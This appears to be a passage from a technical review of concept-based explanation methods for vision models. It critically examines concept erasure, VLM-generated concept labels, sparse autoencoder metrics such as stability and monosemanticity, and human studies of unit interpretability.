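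*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* defines erasing a concept as setting its strength to zero while leaving all others unchanged, and concedes that erasure procedures may alter other concepts in practice. With 5,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions, some concepts can't be erased in this sense at all. Suppose each concept's strength is the projection of the activation onto its direction, and a third direction is the sum of the directions for "beak" and "wing". An image with beak 2 and wing 1 then always has 3 of the third concept, which can't be set to zero without changing beak or wing.

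The mismatch that Kumar and Ahuja blamed for part of the SURF errors on Caltech-101 also grows, because each direction is fitted to images of one class but applied to images of all the others. For any ImageNet picture, only 5 of the 5,000 concept values belong to the predicted class, and the other 4,995 come from concepts fitted to images of other classes. A direction for piano keys may respond strongly to a zebra's stripes, because fitting it to piano pictures didn't require distinguishing keys from stripes.

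With more classes, SURF's average score error also becomes less sensitive to errors on the predicted class, which is the class that matters. A surrogate that is wrong by 10 points on the predicted class and right on all others has a score error of about 0.10 points with 101 classes and 0.01 points with 1,000.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents an interactive display of the most important concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet. Akash and colleagues needed 0.5 seconds per class to fit CRAFT and 2.6 seconds to fit FACE, so 1,000 classes would take about 8 minutes with CRAFT and 43 minutes with FACE. A person checking 5,000 concepts at one minute each would need about 83 hours.

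Akash and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet classes, while some earlier studies covered as few as ten. This is valuable evidence that such methods work on more than a few chosen classes. But LAD also fits its concepts one class at a time, so the study amounts to 500 separate tests and doesn't show what happens when the concepts of one class are applied to images of another.

The most direct fix is to use a single set of concepts for all classes. FaCT builds this into the network, so "striped fur" is the same concept for a zebra as for a tiger. However, this requires a new model, so FaCT can't explain one already in use. The FaCT paper also acknowledges that the method's concepts are not guaranteed to be interpretable. Sparse autoencoders also learn a shared set of concepts, but leave the original model unchanged.

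### Concept labels from other models

Few large image collections have concept labels, so researchers often generate them with a vision-language model. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared these labels with the original ones on three datasets. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of the model's "present" labels that are correct. The second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model detects.

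| Source of labels | 3D Shapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels were worst on 3D Shapes, although its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that these generated scenes are unlike the images used to train vision-language models.

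Grounding DINO's result on CUB looks almost too high. CUB's workers agree with its class-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, partly because some attributes are hidden in the photograph, so a detector that reported only visible attributes would be unlikely to do much better. It could if the researchers asked it only about the attributes of the bird's species, but they may not have done this.

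Poor concept labels did not necessarily lower class accuracy. On CUB, LF-CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP, had a class F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary bottleneck model trained on the original labels. But its concepts had an average AUC of 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary model. An AUC of 0.25 should mean that the concepts rank images far worse than guessing, which is hard to believe for an average over 112 concepts. The exact value is therefore somewhat doubtful, though the gap between the two models is still large.

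The errors matter more when the same source also supplies the test labels. In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 bird photographs showed webbed feet or water but not both. Suppose a detector labels a bird as having webbed feet whenever the photograph shows water. A model that learns this mistake scores 100% against the detector's labels and ranks above a model that recognises webbed feet correctly, which scores 94%.

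In ConEx, GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and GroundedSAM, a segmentation system, marks where they are. ConEx builds its concept vectors from some of these segments and tests them on others. This is a weakness because any systematic mistake by GroundedSAM affects both sets, even though the test images are new. The test also favours ConEx over ACE, ICE and MCD, which do not build their concepts from GroundedSAM's segments.

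Concept labels can even reveal an image's class. For each training image, Shi and colleagues run a detector only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's true class. In their main experiments, they treat all other concepts as absent. If "yellow beak" is on the list for hornbills but not for toucans, a toucan's yellow beak is labeled "absent".

Their correction experiment also depends on automatic labels. Raising the concepts labelled as present increased accuracy, while the same corrections with shuffled labels lowered it to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB. This control shows that the choice of concepts matters. However, if the test labels came from the same procedure, each correction also contained a hint about the true class, and shuffling removed that hint along with the concepts' meaning. A fairer test would run the detector for every concept on every image, which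 would take much more computation.

Experts can improve the labels by correcting a small part of them. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) spreads expert labels from a few images to the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an image's labels from those of similar images and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of bottleneck models guided only by a vision-language model, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

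Labeling 1% of the 4,800 CUB training images in the 2025 comparison means labeling 48 images for 112 concepts, which takes 5,376 labels. Labeling 1% of a million ImageNet images for the 3,602 concepts that ConEx uses would take about 36 million. The method also measures similarity with the vision-language model's embedding, so it may not separate webbed feet from water if the embedding doesn't. Experts should therefore also label a separate test set, even if it covers only the most important concepts.

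A less laborious option uses no image labels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* passes several captions about a concept through CLIP's text encoder and averages the results to get a direction. To explain another network, it fits a linear map between that network's activations and CLIP's. This makes it easy to add thousands of concepts, but errors in the map and in how CLIP encodes the words carry over into the explanation.

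### Testing the encoder or the added classifier

Suppose a researcher freezes a ViT-B encoder, adds a linear classifier for Caltech-101's 101 classes, and finds that an explanation reproduces the class scores well. The classifier has about 78,000 weights, compared with about 86 million in the encoder. A last-layer test starts from the embedding for both the model and the surrogate, so the score would be the same for any encoder that produced the same embeddings.

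A small dataset doesn't even test the whole embedding. For two classes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the prediction depends only on

$$(w_A - w_B) \cdot z$$

apart from a constant. This is a single direction out of 768. In general, the class probabilities for $C$ classes depend on at most $C - 1$ directions, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Caltech-101. A concept outside those directions could be wrong without affecting any prediction. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all 768 directions can matter.

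Fine-tuning the whole network includes the encoder in the experiment but also changes it. The explanation then describes a Caltech-101 classifier that started from a large vision model and may no longer represent images as the original model did.

Pretraining on the test task can also make methods harder to compare. In the 2025 comparison by Debole and colleagues, LaBo had a class score of 0.27 on CUB, while the other models scored between 0.60 and 0.69. LaBo was the only one without a network already trained on CUB, and the researchers consider this the reason for its poor result. They recommend such pretraining wherever possible. This is sensible for accuracy, but a ranking of concept methods may then partly reflect differences between their starting networks.

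A better test of a general encoder would keep it frozen, find the concepts once on varied images, and then check those concepts with classifiers for many different tasks. Concepts that work for only one classifier would fail the test. Each task would need a labelled dataset and a new classifier, and the test still wouldn't show how the encoder computes its concepts.

### Benchmark images in the pretraining data

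Large vision models train on huge collections of web images, and many benchmark photographs, including CUB's, also come from the web. An encoder may therefore have trained on the images that researchers use to test its explanations.

The effect of memorised test images depends on the measure. Concept accuracy could be too high, because a vision-language model trained on a photograph captioned "American redstart" may infer the bird's attributes from its name. Deletion tests and surrogates compare an explanation with the model's own output, so memorised images don't distort them in the same way. But a model may be more confident on familiar images, which makes its top class easier to reproduce. In experiments with people, participants have fewer chances to show that they understand a model if it makes few mistakes on the test images.

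If the pretraining collection is public, researchers can search it for copies of the test images and report scores with and without them. This is possible for LAION-2B, which was used to train one set of CLIP weights that Akash and colleagues used, but OpenAI has not released the collection used to train the original CLIP. Searching billions of images also takes a lot of computation, and edited or cropped copies are easy to miss.

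New photographs, taken after the encoder's training ended, avoid the problem but need new labels. Generated images such as FunnyBirds come with perfect labels, and new ones can be made for each test. However, the poor labels on 3D Shapes suggest that vision-language models handle some generated images badly. A low score on such images could reflect their unfamiliar style, so the safest check is a small set of new photographs labelled by hand.

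## Evidence on concepts found inside large vision models

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of the problems that older methods have with large vision models. They accept negative activations, and they learn one set of concepts for all classes without concept labels. Researchers have trained them on CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models, often with thousands of concepts. Since there are no labels to compare these concepts with, most of the evidence about them comes from other kinds of scores.

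### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of concept amounts $u$, then uses those amounts to rebuild the activation:

$$u = \sigma\big((a - b)W\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = uV^{\mathsf{T}} + b$$

$V$ is the dictionary, with one concept per column, and training adjusts $W$, $V$ and the constant $b$ to bring $\hat{a}$ close to $a$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the amounts to zero. The common TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest. The dictionary can have many more columns than the activation has numbers. For example, a dictionary 64 times as wide as an activation of 768 numbers has 49,152 columns.

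Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions reproduce. They also report sparsity, the average number of concepts active at once, because almost any large dictionary can rebuild an activation if it can use all its directions. They count unused directions too, since these never become active and make a dictionary seem to contain more concepts than it does. A fourth measure is how much the predictions change when the rebuilt activations are fed into the rest of the network, as in ICE's fidelity measures.

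### Good reconstruction with bad concepts

An autoencoder can have a high $R^2$ and still change the classifier's predictions. Suppose the toy classifier's activation also includes brightness, which affects neither class's score. Brightness accounts for 97% of the variance, and beak, wing and water for 1% each. An autoencoder that rebuilds everything except the wing, which it always sets to its average of 0.2, has an $R^2$ of 99%. For a photograph with beak 3, wing 1 and water 2, the real scores are 7 for class A and 6 for class B. The rebuilt activation gives A a score of only 5.4, so the prediction changes from A to B.

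Kumar and Ahuja likewise call reconstruction error a proxy for faithfulness, with no clear link to prediction errors. Researchers working on language models often measure the change in the model's output instead, for example by the divergence between the original and new probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja accept such measures for comparing autoencoders, but object that readers can't judge from a single value whether an explanation is good enough.

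Measures of the output can also rank methods differently. In the Caltech-101 tests on InceptionV3, the sparse autoencoder had by far the lowest score error but matched the network's top class on only 72.0% of images, compared with 89.1% for MCD.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary's directions are meaningful. A dictionary with one direction for each of the network's own units reconstructs every activation perfectly without explaining anything. Sparsity rules out this trivial solution, but many different sparse dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, and they can't all be the list of concepts the model uses.

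### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

A dictionary is stable if the method finds the same concepts when it runs again or on another sample of images. If the dictionary is unstable, a developer may trace a mistake to a concept that disappears in the next run.

In their framework paper, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. They paired concepts across subsets to maximize overall similarity, then compared the paired directions. Across three convolutional networks, including ResNet50, instability ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means clustering, from 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and from 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA.

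PCA probably did badly because it orders directions by variance. When two directions have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample of images can rotate them into two new ones. PCA would return the same directions every time on the same images, so a test that changes only the random starting point would not reveal this weakness.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran that second kind of test on large vision models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They trained each method four times on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and changed only the random seed. For two dictionaries with $k$ directions each, their measure is the average cosine under the best pairing $\pi$:

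$$\text{Stability}(V, V') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(v_j,\ v'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

If one run finds beak, wing and water, and the best partners in another run have cosines of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the stability is 0.7. (Here higher is better, whereas the 2023 figures measure instability.)

The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Convex-NMF and Semi-NMF are variants of NMF that accept negative activations. The last column shows how far the dictionary's directions are from real activations, and lower is better.

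| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, original version | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations much better than the methods related to NMF but were much less stable. Changing 5 or 10% of the data instead of the seed gave similar results. Every method left few directions unused, so dead dictionary entries don't explain the TopK version's low stability.

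A stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts remain and the other half are new, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest as a first approximation. It could also mean that every concept has a partner at a cosine of 0.5, so that none survived intact. Reporting the share of concepts with a close partner, say above 0.9, would distinguish the two. A stability of 0.54 is far above chance, since two sets of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score no more than about 0.13.

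### Tying concepts to real activations

The relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder (RA-SAE) addresses this instability by restricting its directions, which an ordinary autoencoder can place anywhere. It first uses k-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. It then builds each direction as a weighted average of these centres, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, plus a small free adjustment. This prevents a direction from pointing far away from all the activations the model produces.

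On DINOv2, RA-SAE matched the TopK autoencoder's reconstruction to within 0.2 points while raising stability from 0.542 to an impressive 0.927. This also confirms that $R^2$ can't be used to choose between dictionaries, since the two methods had nearly the same $R^2$ but differed widely in how closely a second run reproduced the first.

Some of the gain in stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, it starts as a fixed selection of the cluster centres. Unless the researchers recomputed the centres for each run, all four runs began from the same dictionary, while an ordinary autoencoder normally begins from random directions. Starting the TopK autoencoder from the same centres every time would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint. The directions are also close to real activations largely because they are averages of them.

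Stability is a requirement but not the goal, since a program that always returned the same 2,000 arbitrary directions would have a perfect stability score.

The researchers therefore also tested whether the dictionary contains the directions that a classifier uses. To compute their plausibility score, they found the dictionary direction closest to each class's weight vector and averaged the similarities over the classes. With 32,000 concepts on a vision transformer, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.29 and the best version of RA-SAE scored 0.50. With 512 concepts, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.13, hardly better than the score of about 0.11 that 512 random directions would get if the transformer has 768 dimensions, as ViT-B does.

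On the network ConvNeXt, the version of RA-SAE that did best with large dictionaries did worse than the TopK autoencoder with 512 or 1,000 concepts. Kumar and Ahuja object to the score because it is based only on the closest direction for each class and can't be converted into an error in the output. A dictionary with the direction "whatever raises the network's score for herons" would also do very well on this measure.

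Among the paper's 16,000 concepts from DINOv2, one responds to the shadows of dogs and another to barbers but not their clients. Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model may use shadows to judge depth. The pictures alone can't confirm this, because they show what activates the concept, not how the model uses it.

### Whether a direction responds to one thing

A direction is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, such as parrots, and polysemantic if it responds to several, such as mobile phones and rulers. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a label-free score for monosemanticity. A separate image model, usually DINOv2, measures how similar each pair of images is. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the direction.

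Suppose a direction responds with strength 1 to two photographs of parrots and 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. The pair of parrots then has a weight of 1, and each pairing of a parrot with the ruler has a weight of 0.1. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1.2, or about 0.77.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to sparse autoencoders trained on several layers of a CLIP model. The best directions scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the width of the dictionary, while the best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01. A high best score doesn't mean that most directions score well, though. The widest dictionaries always contained a direction that scored 1.00, but their average at the last layer was only 0.13. A wider dictionary is more likely to contain one excellent direction, and a direction that responds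 to just two nearly identical photographs could get a perfect score.

The table shows what happened at the last layer when they allowed more concepts to be active at once.

| Active concepts | $R^2$ | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Reconstruction improved as the average direction became less focused, so choosing an autoencoder by $R^2$ alone would mean picking the one with the least coherent concepts.

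The method's rescaling makes the comparison with CLIP's own units less convincing. Before weighting pairs of images, the method rescales each direction's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a unit takes both negative and positive values, a typical image then gets a weight near the middle, so nearly every pair counts and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. This would explain why the last layer's units had almost identical scores, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. An autoencoder's concepts are inactive for most images, so their scores depend on far fewer pairs. A fairer comparison would use the images that most strongly activate each unit or concept.

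The scores also depend on which image model rates the similarities. With a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the last layer's own units scored 0.48 and the autoencoders averaged between 0.54 and 0.62. The autoencoders still scored higher, but a score can't be interpreted without knowing which model rated the images.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two directions and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions from a pool of 71 people. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, close to guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% for the largest differences.

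This is good evidence that large differences in the score are visible to people. But the study measures coherence, much like the intruder test for CRAFT, because both the score and the question concern how similar a set of images looks. Participants didn't name the concepts, judge weaker activations or predict anything about CLIP.

A second experiment tested whether the directions affect the output of LLaVA, a question-answering model that uses CLIP as its encoder. The researchers inserted the autoencoder after the encoder, set one concept's value to 100 and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. They repeated this for 1,000 concepts and measured how well each word fitted the images that most activate the concept. The fit rose from 0.212 without the change to 0.259 with it. Images paired with their correct class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs averaged 0.185.

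The directions therefore tend to push the answer towards what their images show, which the similarity score could not establish. But a value of 100 may be far outside the normal range, so the experiment doesn't show that LLaVA relies on these concepts when it describes an ordinary photograph.

### Larger models and the meaning of single units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models are easier to interpret. They might be, because a network with more units might not need to use one unit for several features. The study used more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included two CLIP models trained on 400 million images.

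Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and more training images didn't improve their accuracy, and they did slightly worse on the more modern ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet.

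The 80% accuracy also came from the easiest version of the task, where the two new images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. People had understood what a unit responds to most strongly but not how it behaves on other images. This casts doubt on any study that judges a concept by its top images, including the human check by Pach and colleagues.

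The result also supports the suspicion that the monosemanticity score is biased against ordinary units. Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between units of the same network, whereas CLIP's units receive practically identical scores. The two studies used different CLIP models and layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 16,000 concepts that RA-SAE found in DINOv2 would cost about $57,000. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of the networks, according to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic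 Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A workshop version of the paper adds a new experiment with people to validate the score.

This makes the method more credible, but it isn't an independent replication of the finding about scale, because two of the three researchers also ran the original study and the ranking comes from the same human data. The 2023 study also examined only single units. Many researchers now believe that networks spread a feature over several units. If so, a larger model could contain clearer concepts even though its individual units are no easier to interpret.

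### Trained dictionaries against random ones

If a sparse autoencoder has found real concepts, it should do better than one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison on a CLIP model, using trained autoencoders from four layers and random ones of the same shape. The study chose directions from each that were active less than 0.1% of the time and displayed images at several activation levels, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile.

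Some trained directions at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many remained ambiguous, and the study concludes that the difference is "not always sharp". The comparison was by eye, without a score or a panel of participants, so it can't show how much training helps.

Random directions can look meaningful because CLIP already places similar images close together. The few images furthest along any direction will often resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction. The monosemanticity score could have the same problem, which would be easy to check by applying it to random autoencoders.

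In the study's tests on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder whose dictionary stayed frozen during training had an $R^2$ of 0.43, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained one. The gap was much smaller when a simple classifier used only the single best concept to detect a known property, with an accuracy of 0.67 for the frozen dictionary and 0.72 for the trained one. On a test of changing the model's behaviour through its concepts, the scores were 0.56 and 0.72. Training helped on all three measures, but a dictionary that learned nothing can evidently still do fairly well on the classification test. It is unknown whether the same is true of vision models.

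### The same methods on small datasets and large models

None of these studies ranks the same methods by the same score on both an ordinary small image dataset and a large vision model. The framework paper compared clustering, PCA and NMF on convolutional networks, while *Archetypal SAE* replaced plain NMF with variants of it. Kumar and Ahuja compared seven methods on Caltech-101 using convolutional networks, but used their vision transformer for a different task, estimating people's ages. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applied CLIP to two small datasets, RIVAL-10 and EuroSAT, but compared ways of erasing concepts rather than ways of finding them. A ranking from one setting may not hold in another, since the order of bottleneck models in CBX-Bench changed between datasets.

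Methods related to NMF were stable on DINOv2, as NMF had been on ten ImageNet classes. In both settings, the methods that reconstructed activations best were among the least stable. RA-SAE is the exception. It uses k-means centres, so its stability fits the earlier finding that k-means is very stable.

Another benchmark from *Archetypal SAE* comes closest to a direct comparison. It keeps the images fixed and changes the network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues generated twelve small datasets of 2,000 images. Each image shows four objects, such as different gems, from a known list of 9 to 20. They gave every method as many concepts as there were objects. For each object, they found the concept and threshold that best predict whether it is in the image. The table gives the average accuracy.

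| Method | ResNet50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| PCA | 82.9% | 79.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| RA-SAE | 96.0% | 94.5% |

RA-SAE clearly did best on both networks, and k-means did worst of these five methods on both. PCA beat the TopK autoencoder on ResNet50 but lost to it on DINOv2. The gaps between PCA and the TopK autoencoder are under two points and may be noise, but they don't support using ResNet50 results to choose between PCA and a sparse autoencoder for DINOv2.

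The accuracy figures also overstate performance, for the same reason that a detector can score 95% without ever finding a red crown. If all objects are equally common, each appears in 4 of 9 pictures in the dataset with the shortest object list and in 4 of 20 in the dataset with the longest. Always answering "absent" would then be right 56% of the time in the first dataset and 80% in the second. Most of the methods are therefore only moderately better than a concept that never responds. RA-SAE still has a clear lead after correcting for this, but its result comes from dictionaries of at most 20 concepts, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it would separate objects equally well among thousands.
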